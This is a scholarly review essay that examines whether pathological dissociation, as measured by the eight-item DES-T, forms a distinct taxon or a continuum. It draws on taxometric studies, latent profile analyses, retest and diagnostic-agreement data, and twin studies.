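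Amnesia was the least consistent cluster across studies. In an earlier network analysis of 668 German inpatients, Wülfing and Spitzer excluded most of the items that formed the amnesia cluster in the London study because the items' positions were unstable. The detachment cluster in their analysis also contained elements of amnesia. Amnesia might be inconsistent because it has two causes, as Brown supposes, or because few patients report it. The London study didn't recruit from services for dissociative disorders, so it couldn't show how the symptoms relate to one another in DID.

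### Two dimensions inside one taxon

These results matter to the dispute over a type because the eight DES-T items don't stay together.

| DES-T item | Factor in the Italian sample | Cluster in Wülfing and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 3: finding oneself somewhere with no idea how | Compartmentalization | Removed as unstable |
| 5: new belongings one doesn't remember buying | Compartmentalization | Amnesia |
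| 8: failing to recognise friends or family | Compartmentalization | Amnesia |
| 7: watching oneself as if watching another person | Detachment | Depersonalization and derealization |
| 12: other people and the world seeming unreal | Detachment | Depersonalization and derealization |
| 13: one's body not seeming one's own | Detachment | Depersonalization and derealization |
| 27: hearing voices inside one's head | Detachment | Depersonalization and derealization |
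| 22: feeling almost like two people | Absorption | Absorption |

A high DES-T score can therefore mean a lot of detachment, a lot of amnesia or some of each. In the Italian sample, the score correlated more strongly with detachment (0.86) than with compartmentalization (0.70). The table also conflicts in part with the account of Holmes and colleagues. Brown treats hallucination-like experiences and altered identity as compartmentalization, but the item about hearing voices falls under detachment and the item about feeling like two people falls under absorption.

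Two unrelated dimensions could also have produced the taxometric curves of 1996. If detachment and compartmentalization are uncorrelated continua, an item measuring one and an item measuring the other would have a covariance of zero in an ordinary sample. But suppose a sample has equal numbers of controls and patients with MPD, and the patients average two standard deviations higher on both items. Even if the items are unrelated within each group, the mixture theorem gives a covariance of 1.00 across the whole sample, and the MAXCOV curve is a hill.

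Pairing items only across factors, as Waller and colleagues did, can't protect against this possibility. The less closely detachment and compartmentalization are related, the lower the nuisance covariance between them and the clearer the peak in the curve.

This shows only that two dimensions could look like one taxon. The explanation is also less convincing for the taxon in the Vietnam veterans, who were not a sample of extremes.

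### Profiles of patients

If the two processes are separate, some patients should have much more of one than the other. Millman, Hunter and colleagues (*Symptom variability in depersonalization-derealization disorder*) looked for such patients among 303 people with depersonalization disorder, assessed at a London research unit between 1999 and 2019. They applied latent profile analysis to nine scores: one for anxiety, three from the DES and five from the Cambridge Depersonalization Scale, which measures feelings of unreality in more detail.

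Five classes fit the data best. Three of them, containing 204 people, differed mainly in overall severity. Of the other two, the "high depersonalization" class of 67 people scored higher on every part of the Cambridge scale, while the "high dissociation" class of 32 reported more amnesia and absorption. Differences in severity alone can't produce this pattern, because the more severe class should score higher on everything.

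But the crossover may come more from the questionnaires than from the symptoms. On the DES's own depersonalization items, the two classes scored about the same, 46.2 for the high depersonalization class and 49.8 for the other. Millman and colleagues suggest that people rated their depersonalization differently when the surrounding questions concerned other dissociative symptoms. If so, part of the difference between the classes comes from which questionnaire people were answering. Because everyone in the study had depersonalization disorder, it also couldn't have found people with compartmentalization alone.

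Kratzer, Tschöke and colleagues, in *Severe dissociative experiences beyond detachment in a large clinical sample of inpatients*, studied a broader group, 1,360 patients admitted to a German trauma clinic with PTSD. They entered the eight DES-T items separately into a latent profile analysis, along with measures of childhood trauma and PTSD symptoms, and settled on three classes:

- 178 patients had PTSD with almost no dissociation.
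- 445 also had depersonalization, derealization and some confusion about identity.
- 737 had these symptoms along with amnesia and voices.

The third class had symptoms that the second largely lacked, which suggests that patients with high DES-T scores can differ in real ways that the score doesn't show. However, the classes also rise in order of severity. Two independent processes should produce a class with amnesia but little detachment, and none appeared. A model with four classes fitted better, but Kratzer and colleagues rejected it because two of the four differed only slightly in severity. These patients were severely ill, and a group with amnesia but little detachment might well appear in a clinic that treats a wider range of problems, including conversion disorder.

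### Where absorption fits

Absorption has no agreed place in this theory. Brown mentions the widespread view that it is common and harmless, but he builds his two categories from pathological symptoms and assigns absorption to neither. Van der Hart (2004), who also wants a narrower concept, calls absorption "non-dissociative".

Other researchers who divide dissociation into detachment and compartmentalization still count absorption as dissociation of some sort. Humpston, Walsh and colleagues tested 215 healthy people, using the DES to measure detachment and a test of hypnotic suggestibility to measure compartmentalization. They measured absorption separately, as a "functional" dissociative experience outside the clinical range. Millman and colleagues interpreted high absorption, together with amnesia, as a sign of compartmentalization. Wülfing and Spitzer had also suggested that absorption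 might be a facet of compartmentalization.

If absorption belongs to compartmentalization, then compartmentalization is a dimension that extends into everyone's daily life. If absorption isn't dissociation at all, a large part of the DES measures something other than dissociation.

In *Conceptual Unity of Dissociation*, Braude objects that survey data can't settle what dissociation is, because surveys cover only the symptoms their designers already considered relevant. He points out that they tend to neglect hypnotic phenomena in healthy people. For Brown, these phenomena are the mild end of compartmentalization, so a study using only the DES may find a gap at that end because participants weren't asked about them.

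### How a type could survive, and what would settle it

Symptoms that arise through different mechanisms can still characterise a single type of person. Meningitis, for example, is one disease, although it produces fever and a stiff neck in different ways. Carlson, Yates and Sroufe (2009) emphasise that items about amnesia, identity confusion and depersonalization together distinguish people with DID from healthy people and other patients. A defender of the taxon can accept Holmes and colleagues' account of the symptoms and still hold that one class of people is prone to both kinds.

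The two kinds of symptoms might also share a cause. *The Role of Attachment Trauma and Disintegrative Pathogenic Processes* describes a theory in which a child's conflicting experiences of a caregiver produce incompatible states of mind, and the impasse between them leads to detachment. This theory would explain why the symptoms so often occur together, though it doesn't obviously explain why some people have depersonalization disorder without amnesia.

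A better test would analyse the two kinds of symptom separately in a large sample not assembled from extreme groups, since the views predict different results.

| View | Detachment indicators | Compartmentalization indicators | People high on only one kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dissociative type | A taxon | A taxon with the same members | Few |
| One continuum | A continuum | A continuum | Few |
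| Two processes, each varying by degree | A continuum | A continuum | Many |

The results could also be mixed, with detachment forming a continuum and compartmentalization identifying a distinct class of people. That class would be closer to Janet's divided personality than to the taxon proposed in 1996. Holmes and colleagues would still be right that the symptoms differ in kind, but people would also differ in kind.

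The DES has too few compartmentalization items for this purpose. The Detachment and Compartmentalization Inventory, a newer questionnaire, measures both directly, and researchers confirmed its two factors in a community sample of 1,276 Italian adults. But a questionnaire can't distinguish a memory that was never stored from one that a person can't reach. To tell them apart, researchers would need to run an experiment similar to the seizure study with people who have amnesia for a period of intense detachment. If hypnosis brought back memories that others could confirm, the two kinds of amnesia would look much less distinct than Brown assumes.

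## Whether the sample and the items produced the type

The hill-shaped curves that Waller and colleagues reported in 1996 either reflect a real class of people or result from how the researchers chose their sample and items and judged the plots.

### Joining the two ends of a continuum

Researchers can create a pseudotaxon by pooled sampling, which means recruiting patients in one place and healthy people in another and analysing them as one sample. Haslam and colleagues call this compound sampling, and they call the false types it creates "institutional pseudotaxa", a term from David Cole (2004). The boundary of such a type exists only because of how the researchers recruited people.

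Suppose dissociation is a bell-shaped continuum with a standard deviation of 1, and a researcher recruits equal numbers of people from the top 14% and the bottom 14%. The two groups' averages are 3.2 apart. Suppose also that each questionnaire item measures the continuum plus an equal amount of chance variation, so any two items correlate at 0.50 in the population. By the mixture theorem, combining the groups adds 0.25 × 3.2 × 3.2, or 2.56, to the covariance between two items, even though no class exists.

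People in the same group have similar positions on the continuum, so within a group two items have a covariance of only 0.19 and a correlation of 0.16. The usual limit for within-group correlations is 0.30, so a standard check wouldn't reveal the problem.

| Quantity in the example | Whole population | Two ends joined |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance between two items | 1.00 | 2.75 |
| MAXCOV curve: middle of the sample | 0.50 | 2.04 |
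| MAXCOV curve: near the top, with 5% of people above | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The same continuum produces a flat line when everyone is in the sample and a steep hill when the middle is missing.

The example exaggerates one side of the design, because the 1996 controls were ordinary adults, not the least dissociative people available. But it is accurate about the other side, because Waller and colleagues left out all 931 people in the other nine groups, including the patients with PTSD, schizophrenia and eating disorders, whose scores mostly fall in between. Leaving them out made a real taxon easier to detect, but it also increased the risk of producing a false one.

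The practical effect of pooling is less clear. In their 2020 review, Haslam and colleagues coded two forms. Researchers either combine two distinct samples (additive pooling) or take two subgroups from one sample and discard everyone else (subtractive pooling). The 1996 study resembles both, because it used data from several sites and then kept only two of eleven groups.

Among studies that used the CCFI, additive pooling made almost no difference. Its estimated effect was 0.063 on a log-odds scale (p = 0.596), enough to move an average CCFI from 0.40 to 0.41. The estimate for subtractive pooling was 1.043 (p = 0.080), which would move the average from 0.40, indicating a continuum, to about 0.65, indicating a taxon. However, the 95% confidence interval around 0.65 runs from about 0.37 to 0.86, and the estimate comes entirely from newer studies. Only 19 of the 502 findings in the review involved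 subtractive pooling, and some of those had no CCFI.

Toffalini and colleagues reviewed studies of autism, attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and language disorders. Ten of the articles they cover tested whether a whole disorder is a taxon. The five that avoided mixing samples all found a continuum. Of the five that mixed samples or probably did, four reported a taxon. But all four taxa were for autism, and no article tested autism as a whole without mixing samples, so the taxa could reflect either the condition or the design. Two of the mixed studies also analysed ADHD and found a continuum for it, so mixing samples doesn't always produce a type.

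In the 1996 study, patients with MPD also scored far higher than controls on the absorption items. Judging from the group averages, patients scored roughly 46 and controls 8 on the 20 items outside the DES-T, compared with 42 and 1 on the DES-T. If pooling the two groups were enough to create hill-shaped plots, the absorption items should have produced them too, but most of their plots seem to have been ambiguous.

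This is probably the best argument that the 1996 curves were not just a product of pooling. It isn't conclusive, because ordinary adults differ much more in absorption than in amnesia, and that variation blurs the gap between the groups whether or not a taxon exists. Some absorption items must also have produced hills, because each amnesia item was paired with six depersonalization items and six absorption items, and could score above 6 only if at least one absorption pairing looked taxonic.

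### Why zeros can look like a rare type

Most people answer 0 to the DES-T items, so the scores are heavily skewed. Skewed items can make a continuum look as if it contains a small taxon, because answers can't correlate in a part of the sample where nearly everyone gives the same answer.

Suppose two yes-or-no items ask about amnesia, and everyone has some chance of answering yes, which rises gradually with their tendency to dissociate. We sort people into five slices. Within each slice, half the people have a slightly lower chance of answering yes than the other half, and each person's two answers are otherwise unrelated.

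| Slice | Chance of yes in the two halves | Covariance between the items |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0% and 1% | 0.00003 |
| Second | 1% and 3% | 0.0001 |
| Third | 3% and 8% | 0.0006 |
| Fourth | 8% and 20% | 0.0036 |
| Highest | 20% and 50% | 0.0225 |

The chance of a yes answer changes continuously, but the curve stays close to zero and then rises sharply at the end, as it would for a rare taxon.

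Researchers now allow for this by simulating comparison data with similar skew, as in *Pothead or pot smoker?*, a study of cannabis dependence. *Persistently ambiguous*, a study of suicidal thoughts, reports the skewness of every indicator before the analysis. The highest value was 1.29 (a symmetrical distribution has a skewness of 0), whereas a yes-or-no item that 3% of people endorse has a skewness of about 5.5.

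Highly skewed indicators don't make a taxonic result inevitable if the comparison data have the same skew. One of the ADHD studies that Toffalini and colleagues reviewed used indicators with skewness as high as 3.91, and its CCFIs still favoured a continuum. Waller and colleagues had no such comparison data.

Even so, skew alone explains the 1996 curves poorly. It typically produces a curve that still rises at its right-hand end, but the averaged MAXCOV curve peaked only a quarter of a standard deviation above the sample average, with 37% of people at or beyond that point. Pooling explains a peak there much more easily. Skew is a more serious problem for the estimate that 3.3% of the general population belongs to the taxon, because the peak for such a small group would also lie at the right-hand end.

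### Expectations about the answer

Niels Waller rated the 216 initial plots alone, knowing what he hoped to find, and under his rules his expectations could have affected the results. An item needed a score above 6 to pass. One with five clear hills and seven ambiguous plots would score 5 and fail, but if the rater saw a hill in two of the ambiguous plots, it would score 7 and pass. Waller may have been entirely fair, but we can't check his ratings for bias because there was no second rater or blinding.

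The people who provide the data can have expectations too. Beauchaine and Waters (2003) asked undergraduates to rate the admission essays of 75 graduate school applicants on six criteria. They told some that the applicants' later performance covered the full range, and others that the applicants had "either struggled or excelled". They also offered money to the rater who best predicted which applicants had succeeded. The essays were the same, but the first group's ratings looked like a continuum and the second group's looked like a taxon. Beauchaine and Waters concluded that taxometric studies shouldn't rely on rating scales alone.

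On the DES, however, people rate themselves. In *A Taxometric Analysis of Experimenter-Induced Response Bias on Self-Report Data*, Neubauer and McGrath (2004) tested whether self-ratings are as easy to influence. They gave 115 students four personality questionnaires and told about half of them that most people score either very high or very low. Both groups' answers indicated a continuum. They considered the sample too small for firm conclusions, so in *Instructional set and the structure of responses to rating scales*, McGrath, Neubauer and colleagues (2008) repeated the test with 608 students, who rated themselves and someone they knew well on five questionnaires. The instructions again made no apparent difference, and every CCFI was either ambiguous or favoured a continuum.

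These results make it unlikely that a passing suggestion could produce a taxon in self-ratings, but they are less reassuring about patients with MPD. One sentence at the top of a questionnaire is a weak influence compared with a diagnosis and months or years of therapy, in which a patient may learn to interpret a memory lapse as the work of an alter. The students were also rating their self-esteem and confidence, about which most people already have a settled opinion, and did not have to decide whether an odd experience counted as "feeling that one's body does not belong to one".

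### Choosing and testing items on the same people

Waller and colleagues chose the DES-T items because they produced hill-shaped curves in a sample of 456 people, then used the same 456 people to test whether those items indicated a taxon. Any chance feature of the sample that helped an item get selected would also help it in the test. It is therefore unsurprising that all 28 later MAXCOV curves supported a taxon.

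The usual remedy is to choose the items in one half of the sample and test them in the other. Waller and colleagues had 187 unused controls but no unused patients with MPD, so they would have had to split the sample, leaving 228 people in each half. That is fewer than the 300 Ruscio and Wang now recommend.

Selecting items this way probably made the evidence look cleaner than it was, but it is unlikely to have created the taxon, because random noise doesn't easily produce peaks in plot after plot with 456 people. Pooling could produce them, and if it did, splitting the sample wouldn't have helped, because both halves would have had the same gap in the middle.

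### The patients who fell outside the taxon

Waller and colleagues estimated that only about 35% of the sample, or roughly 160 people, belonged to the taxon, so at least 68 of the 228 patients with MPD (30%) must fall outside it. This counts against a simple version of the pooling objection, which predicts an estimate close to 50%. Misdiagnosis could explain some of these patients, but 68 misdiagnoses would be a lot for a sample meant to represent the clearest cases. Some patients may instead have under-reported their symptoms, or the estimate may be too low.

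A continuum could also explain this result. Given the averages and spreads of the two groups, the MAXCOV cutoff is roughly 28 out of 100 on the DES-T. If the patients' scores are approximately bell-shaped, about 74% of patients score above the cutoff. They would make up 37% of the whole sample, the same proportion that Waller and colleagues found. The taxon could therefore consist of patients who score above a certain point on a scale with no break in it.

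The screening cutoff of 30 on the full DES, which was chosen for convenience, also identified 74% of patients with MPD. Because of this match, the size of the taxon is not evidence that it is a real type rather than a group defined by a convenient cutoff. The match doesn't prove that the DES-T cutoff is equally arbitrary, since a good screening test for a real type should also find most of its members.

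### How well the replies hold up

Waller and colleagues mainly argued that taxon members varied a great deal when they answered the objection that they had sampled two ends of a continuum. On their scale, each item has a variance of 1 in the whole sample. The variances of the eight items average 1.03 among taxon members and 0.14 among everyone else.

This rules out the bell-shaped example above, in which the variance within each group would be only about 0.32, but not a skewed continuum. An exponential distribution, for example, has no classes. Most people score close to zero, and the number of people falls smoothly at higher scores. If we cut it so that 35% of people are above the line, the variance is 1.00 above the cut and 0.09 below it, which is close to the 1996 figures.

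Waller and colleagues would reply that on such a continuum, the taxon members' answers would also have been correlated. But the 1996 paper doesn't report those correlations, and Ross, Ellason and Anderson found three factors in patients with DID, which suggests that the correlations were not zero.

Their second reply, that an answer of "never" is a true zero, is correct for the experiences but not for the tendency behind them. Two drivers may both have had no accidents, but differ in their degree of risk because one drives much more dangerously. Similarly, two people who have never found themselves somewhere without knowing how they got there may still differ in how easily it could happen to them.

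The agreement between the three procedures, which Waller and colleagues themselves call "quasi-independent", adds little evidence for a type. If combining patients and controls in one sample created a gap, each procedure would have detected it and put the boundary in about the same place.

Clustered membership probabilities are slightly better evidence of a type than the formula alone would suggest, because the formula doesn't always produce clusters. McGrath and colleagues calculated these probabilities for their students and found them spread across the whole range from 0 to 1, as they should be for a continuum. But we would also expect clusters in a pooled sample, even without a type, because the people most likely to have intermediate probabilities are missing.

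The inconclusive analysis that combined patients with MPD and patients with PTSD may be the most revealing test. Waller and colleagues blamed the result on the size of the sample, but it included 344 people, which is more than the minimum Ruscio and Wang recommend. If the earlier estimate of 160 members was about right, the sample contained plenty of members. It also contained enough non-members, because at least 68 of the patients with MPD fell outside the taxon. The curves had clear peaks when the researchers compared patients with healthy adults, but the peaks became unclear when they replaced the healthy adults with people who also dissociate, as the pooling objection predicts. A defender can reply that the DES-T items separate members from other patients less sharply than from healthy people, which would make the peaks less clear even if the taxon is real.

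### Samples without two extremes

Waller and Ross avoided the pooling problem in 1997 by analysing a general population sample. They also used the DES-T items from the earlier study, so they weren't choosing and testing items on the same people. But their sample had a different weakness, because scores are most skewed in the general population.

The result from the Vietnam veterans is harder to attribute to mixing two groups. Veterans with and without PTSD should differ much less in their average scores than patients with MPD and healthy adults do, and the covariance that mixing adds depends on the square of that difference. Two groups of equal size whose averages differ by 1 add only 0.25 to the covariance, about a tenth of the 2.56 in the earlier example.

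Mixing veterans with and without PTSD in one sample is also unlikely to have created the taxon. If it had, the taxon should have separated those two groups, but about two thirds of the veterans with PTSD were outside it, and about a fifth of its members didn't have PTSD.

Skew could still explain the result from Waelde, Silvern and Fairbank, who had a small sample and published two years before researchers began to generate comparison data with matching skew. A critic who wants one explanation for all three studies would have to choose skew, which fits the general population result best and the 1996 result worst. Otherwise, the critic could argue that pooling explains the 1996 result and skew explains the other two. This account is less simple but perfectly possible, because the studies had different weaknesses.

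### A study that could decide

The quickest test would use the original data, if they survive. Researchers could put back the 931 people from the other groups and the 187 unused controls, then compare the curves with simulated ones that have the same skew. If adding the people in the middle removed the peaks in the curves, pooling would be the likely cause of those peaks. If the peaks remained, the case for a type would be much stronger, although the full pool of 1,574 also combines separate samples.

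A decisive study would need a new sample, recruited without regard to diagnosis. At a base rate of 3.3%, a sample of about 4,500 people would include 150 members of the taxon. The researchers could choose the best items in one half of the sample and test them in the other, which would still include about 75 members. They would set the rules for choosing items in advance and rely on a CCFI profile, which doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of the curves or on the 1997 estimate.

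Researchers should also check beforehand that the method can detect a taxon of only about 3%. McGrath and colleagues point out that if the simulated taxon and simulated continuum produce very similar curves, the procedure may be no use for that data set. A result in favour of a continuum would count against the type only if a real taxon of that size would have produced a different result.

The same survey could measure the effect of pooling. Researchers could take the highest and lowest scorers on absorption, which all sides accept is a continuum, and analyse them as if they were patients and controls. If absorption then looked like a taxon, that would show that the 1996 design can create a type from DES answers. If it didn't, pooling would be a much less convincing explanation for the curves that Waller and colleagues found.

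## Whether class membership is stable, fits diagnosis and has its own causes

Pooled samples and skewed items can both make a continuum look like a taxon, so it makes sense to look for evidence other than the shape of a taxometric curve. If the class of chronic dissociators that Waller and colleagues describe exists, someone who belongs to it should normally still belong to it two months later. Most members should have a dissociative disorder, and membership should have causes that ordinary absorption doesn't share.

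Researchers can't observe class membership directly, so they infer it from answers to the DES-T, usually by calculating a membership probability. Poor results may therefore come from errors in the test even if the taxon exists. An inaccurate test for meningitis would label many healthy people as patients, and different people each time, even though meningitis is a real disease. Poor results are evidence against the taxon only if a plausible amount of test error can't explain them.

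### Testing the same people twice

Watson (2003), in *Investigating the Construct Validity of the Dissociative Taxon*, tested 465 undergraduates twice, two months apart. Most students classed as taxon members on one occasion were classed as non-members on the other. Taxon scores were only modestly stable, much less stable than continuous measures of dissociation or the Big Five personality traits. Watson concluded that the results challenge the existence of the taxon.

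It seems unlikely that most members of a class defined by chronic symptoms left it within two months. Misclassification could make it look as if they did, because members are rare. Suppose that 3.3% of students belong to the taxon, as Waller and Ross estimated for the general population, and that the test identifies 90% of members (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of nonmembers (its specificity). Out of 1,000 students, 33 are members, and the test flags about 30 of them. It also flags about 48 of the 967 nonmembers, so only 38% of those flagged are members.

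Now suppose everyone takes the test again and nobody has changed. If the test's errors on the two occasions are independent, it again flags about 27 of the 30 members and two or three of the 48 non-members, or about 29 of the 78 people (37%). Most people flagged the first time would therefore be classed as non-members the second time, although the taxon in this example is real and perfectly stable.

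This defence works only if the test produces enough false positives.

| Specificity | Flagged at the first test | Share of those flagged who are members | Share of those flagged who are flagged again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7.8% | 38% | 37% |
| 97% | 5.9% | 51% | 47% |
| 99% | 3.9% | 75% | 68% |

If the specificity were 99%, two thirds of those flagged should be flagged again, and Watson's result would be strong evidence against a stable taxon. The example also helps the defence by assuming that errors are independent. A student who misunderstands a question in March will probably misunderstand it in May, so more false positives should recur than in the example.

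Watson found that taxon scores were less stable than continuous measures, which is harder to explain away. In the simplest version of a taxon, the items are unrelated within each group, so membership is the only lasting difference between people that the eight items detect. A correctly calculated membership probability should then be more stable than any other score based on the same items, because it gives the most weight to whatever distinguishes members and the least to chance.

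There are two ways to reconcile this with a taxon. First, the DES-T may perform poorly because it has so few items, as Chiu, Tseng and colleagues (2016) suggest in *Misattributing the Source of Self-Generated Representations Related to Dissociative and Psychotic Symptoms*. Longer questionnaires give steadier scores because chance variation in single answers averages out. Second, people might also differ by degree within each group, and those differences could be stable too. This second explanation still allows for a taxon, but not the simplest version of one.

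Scores on the full DES stay fairly steady for much longer than two months. Ikeda and Urano cite a correlation of 0.78 over one year, and found adequate stability among Japanese adults they retested after three and a half years. Class membership can change even when scores are fairly steady, because a small change in score can move a person across the cutoff. This may be why *Improving care for SUD patients with complex trauma*, a study of women with PTSD and addictions, can describe the DES-T as having good retest reliability despite Watson's findings.

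A continuum can produce nearly the same retest result as a taxon. Suppose there is no taxon, dissociation follows a bell curve, and scores on the two occasions correlate at 0.6. If the test flags the top 7.8% each time, about 36% of the people it flags the first time will be flagged again. The earlier example, which assumed a real taxon, gave 37%, so Watson's main finding can't distinguish a taxon from a continuum.

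A third test could help distinguish a taxon from a continuum. In the taxon example, 92% of people flagged twice are members, and 83% of everyone flagged twice would be flagged a third time. On the continuum, only about 53% would be, because many of those flagged twice are just above the cutoff and could easily fall below it. The contrast would be weaker if the same people were false positives every time. In a sample of 4,500, roughly 130 people would be flagged twice under either view, which is enough to tell 83% from 53%. Nobody appears to have published such a study.

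### Members without a diagnosis and patients outside the taxon

Modestin and Erni (2004), in *Testing the dissociative taxon*, gave the DES to 276 students and 204 psychiatric inpatients in Switzerland. The taxon included 2.9% of the students and 12.7% of the patients, or about 8 and 26 people. They then interviewed patients with higher DES scores using the Dissociative Disorders Interview Schedule and found no significant relationship between taxon membership and a diagnosis of a dissociative disorder. They concluded that membership means more frequent dissociative experiences but not necessarily a disorder.

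The interviews covered only patients who already reported a good deal of dissociation, so the study compared class members with other high scorers. This is a harder test than comparing them with patients in general, and with so few members, a moderate relationship could easily miss statistical significance. Still, a taxon is supposed to distinguish its members from people who merely score high.

Another survey of psychiatric inpatients, cited in *Trauma and Dissociation in China*, used the same interview and found almost the opposite. The interview agreed with taxon membership at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It agreed less well with clinicians' ratings (0.71) and with another diagnostic interview (0.74). However, the survey sorted patients only into DID, unspecified dissociative disorder and no dissociative disorder. The DES-T should separate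 these groups well, because Waller and colleagues chose its items to identify people with DID.

The Chinese study itself covered 1,345 people in Shanghai. Psychiatrists conducted the interviews without knowing the questionnaire results.

| Group in Shanghai | People | Dissociative disorder at interview | Taxon members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric inpatients | 423 | 7 | 6 |
| Psychiatric outpatients | 304 | 15 | 6 |
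| Factory workers | 618 | 2 | 3 |

The article doesn't report how many of the 24 people with a dissociative disorder were in the taxon, but the number can't be more than 14 (six inpatients, six outpatients and two workers). At least 10 were therefore outside it.

This result may be less damaging to the taxon than it looks, because ten of the 24 people had dissociative amnesia or fugue (sudden travel or wandering with amnesia). Either can be a single episode, whereas the taxon is meant to include only people who dissociate chronically. If these ten were the ones outside the taxon, the test and the interview would agree almost perfectly. But the published totals are equally compatible with much worse agreement.

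Depersonalization disorder is a better test because it is usually chronic. In *Examination of the Pathological Dissociation Taxon in Depersonalization Disorder*, Simeon, Knutelska and colleagues (2003) calculated membership probabilities for 100 people with this diagnosis. Sixty-four had a probability above 0.80, and about a third were below 0.10. To detect the disorder, Simeon and colleagues recommend using a low DES-T cutoff of 13 rather than the probabilities. That cutoff identified 81% of the patients.

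The split doesn't mean there are two types of depersonalization patient. Only three of the eight items describe depersonalization or derealization. In the earlier worked example, scoring above the cut on two more items raised a person's probability of class membership from 0.03 to 0.98. Two patients with equally severe depersonalization could therefore have probabilities at opposite extremes because one of them also hears voices and sometimes feels like two people.

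It is still a problem that a third of these patients are outside the taxon. Depersonalization is part of the definition of pathological dissociation, so a class that includes everyone with chronic pathological dissociation should include nearly all of them. The result makes more sense if detachment and compartmentalization are separate processes, since people could then have severe depersonalization without amnesia. At least 30% of the patients with MPD in the 1996 study were also outside the taxon, which counts against the idea that it is a narrower class, closer to DID, for which depersonalization alone doesn't qualify. Diagnoses are fallible, so a real class need not match any of them, but the more of them it fails to match, the harder it is to say what its members have in common.

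### Students with high membership probabilities

Giesbrecht, Merckelbach and Geraerts (2007), in *The Dissociative Experiences Taxon Is Related to Fantasy Proneness*, calculated membership probabilities for 930 Dutch students and several much smaller groups. They used both the usual cutoff of 0.50 and a stricter one of 0.90.

| Group in Giesbrecht and colleagues | People | Average probability | Members at 0.50 | Members at 0.90 |
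|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy women | 20 | 0.05 | 5.0% | 0% |
| Students | 930 | 0.13 | 13.8% | 7.4% |
| Mood disorders | 19 | 0.16 | 15.8% | 10.5% |
| Women sexually abused in childhood | 55 | 0.27 | 30.9% | 12.7% |
| Schizophrenia | 22 | 0.35 | 36.4% | 27.3% |
| Borderline personality disorder | 20 | 0.38 | 40.0% | 25.0% |

At the stricter cutoff, students did not differ significantly from patients with mood disorders or women who had been abused. Giesbrecht and colleagues thought it very unlikely that 7.4% of students had a dissociative disorder. They note that Leavitt (1999) and Modestin and Erni had already criticised the number of false positives among patients. They conclude that the problem is also serious among students.

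If membership probabilities are accurate, their average in any group should equal the share of members in that group. For these students the average is 0.13, about four times the estimated 3.3% in the general population. Age may explain some of the gap, since the students averaged just under 20 and young people tend to score higher on the DES. The formula may also be at fault. It relies on estimates of how often members and non-members report each experience, and if healthy students report these experiences more often than estimated, it will count too many of them as members.

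Most of this is evidence against the DES-T as a test for individuals. In the retest example, where 3.3% of people belonged to a real taxon, a test with 95% specificity flagged 7.8% of people, close to the 7.4% in Giesbrecht's sample. Other European studies found much lower rates, including 2.9% among Swiss students and the 1.9% that Giesbrecht and colleagues cite from Spitzer and colleagues (2006). These low rates make it harder to defend the taxon by blaming false positives. Many false positives would explain Watson's unstable members and the Dutch students' results, but a test that flags only 2.9% of people must have a specificity of at least 97%, and at 97% nearly half of those flagged should be flagged again.

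Giesbrecht and colleagues also tested whether the DES-T excludes absorption as intended. They correlated three dissociation scores with the absorption items of the DES and with a 25-item questionnaire on fantasy proneness, a tendency towards vivid, deeply involving daydreams.

| Score, among 930 students | Correlation with absorption | Correlation with fantasy proneness |
|---|---|---|
| Full DES | 0.92 | 0.45 |
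| DES-T | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Membership probability | 0.47 | 0.28 |

The 0.92 correlation is partly automatic because the full DES contains the absorption items. The DES-T contains none of them, so 0.68 is a high correlation. It is too high for the DES-T's eight items to be measuring only class membership. Suppose that absorption scores are normally distributed and that the taxon consists of exactly the most absorbed 3.3% of students. Even then, a score that reflected only membership could not correlate with absorption above 0.41. If 13.8% of students were members, the limit would be 0.64.

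Something that varies by degree among ordinary students must therefore affect their DES-T answers. It could be a general tendency to dissociate, as the continuum view holds, or just a habit of choosing higher percentages on questionnaires. Giesbrecht and colleagues also suggest general psychological distress. Whatever it is, the DES-T measures more than the pathological dissociation Waller and colleagues designed it to measure. A class may still exist among the high scorers, but it is harder to find with these items.

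The DES-T correlates slightly less with fantasy proneness (0.41) than the absorption items do (0.44). Giesbrecht and colleagues count this as partial support for the 1996 theory, but the difference is too small to support it much. Membership probabilities have lower correlations, but these are also weak evidence for the theory. Most people have a probability near 0, so the probabilities don't reflect most of the variation among students. They are also unstable, which lowers their correlation with any other measure.

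### Twins and the search for a specific cause

Meehl expected many taxa to have a specific cause, meaning a single factor without which the condition doesn't occur. Many small causes that add together usually produce a continuum instead, as they do for height. He proposed that the specific cause of schizophrenia was an inherited defect of the nervous system, probably due to one gene, and that most people with the defect would never become ill.

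Many small causes can produce a taxon if they have no effect until their total passes a threshold, so a taxon doesn't need a specific cause. But finding a factor that all members share and few other people have would be much better evidence for a dissociative taxon than another set of taxometric curves.

Researchers have looked for inherited causes by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who on average share half of the genes that vary between people. If genes matter, identical twins should be more alike. Doubling the difference between the correlation for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins gives a rough estimate of heritability, the share of the variation between people that genetic differences account for.

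Waller and Ross (1997) found no genetic influence on pathological dissociation. About 45% of the variation came from the environment that twins share, such as their family, and the rest came from experiences that differ between twins and from measurement error. This fits an environmental cause such as abuse within the family.

Later studies found the reverse. Jang, Paris and colleagues (1998) tested more than 300 pairs of adult twins and attributed 48% of the variation in pathological dissociation and 55% of the variation in the non-pathological kind to genes. Becker-Blease and colleagues (2004) used parents' and teachers' ratings of children and adolescents, and also found genetic influence but little or no effect of the shared environment. *Behavioral and molecular genetics of dissociation* (Pieper, Out and colleagues, 2011) tested 184 pairs of adult twins and attributed 45% of the variation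 in dissociative symptoms to genes and 55% to unshared experiences and error.

The 1997 and 2011 results differ only in the correlation they imply for fraternal twins. Both imply a correlation of about 0.45 for identical twins. The 1997 result implies the same correlation for fraternal twins, while the 2011 result implies about 0.22. Measuring the fraternal correlation precisely takes a large sample.

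Jang and colleagues also estimated a correlation of 0.91 between the genetic influences on the two kinds of dissociation, so largely the same genes seem to make people prone to absorption and to amnesia or depersonalization. This is evidence against separate inherited causes for the two kinds of experience. It is much weaker evidence about whether there are two kinds of people, because nearly all the twins in a volunteer sample would be outside the taxon. If members make up 3.3% of a sample and score two standard deviations higher than everyone else, membership accounts for only about 11% of the variation in scores, and a twin study of scores mostly explains the other 89%.

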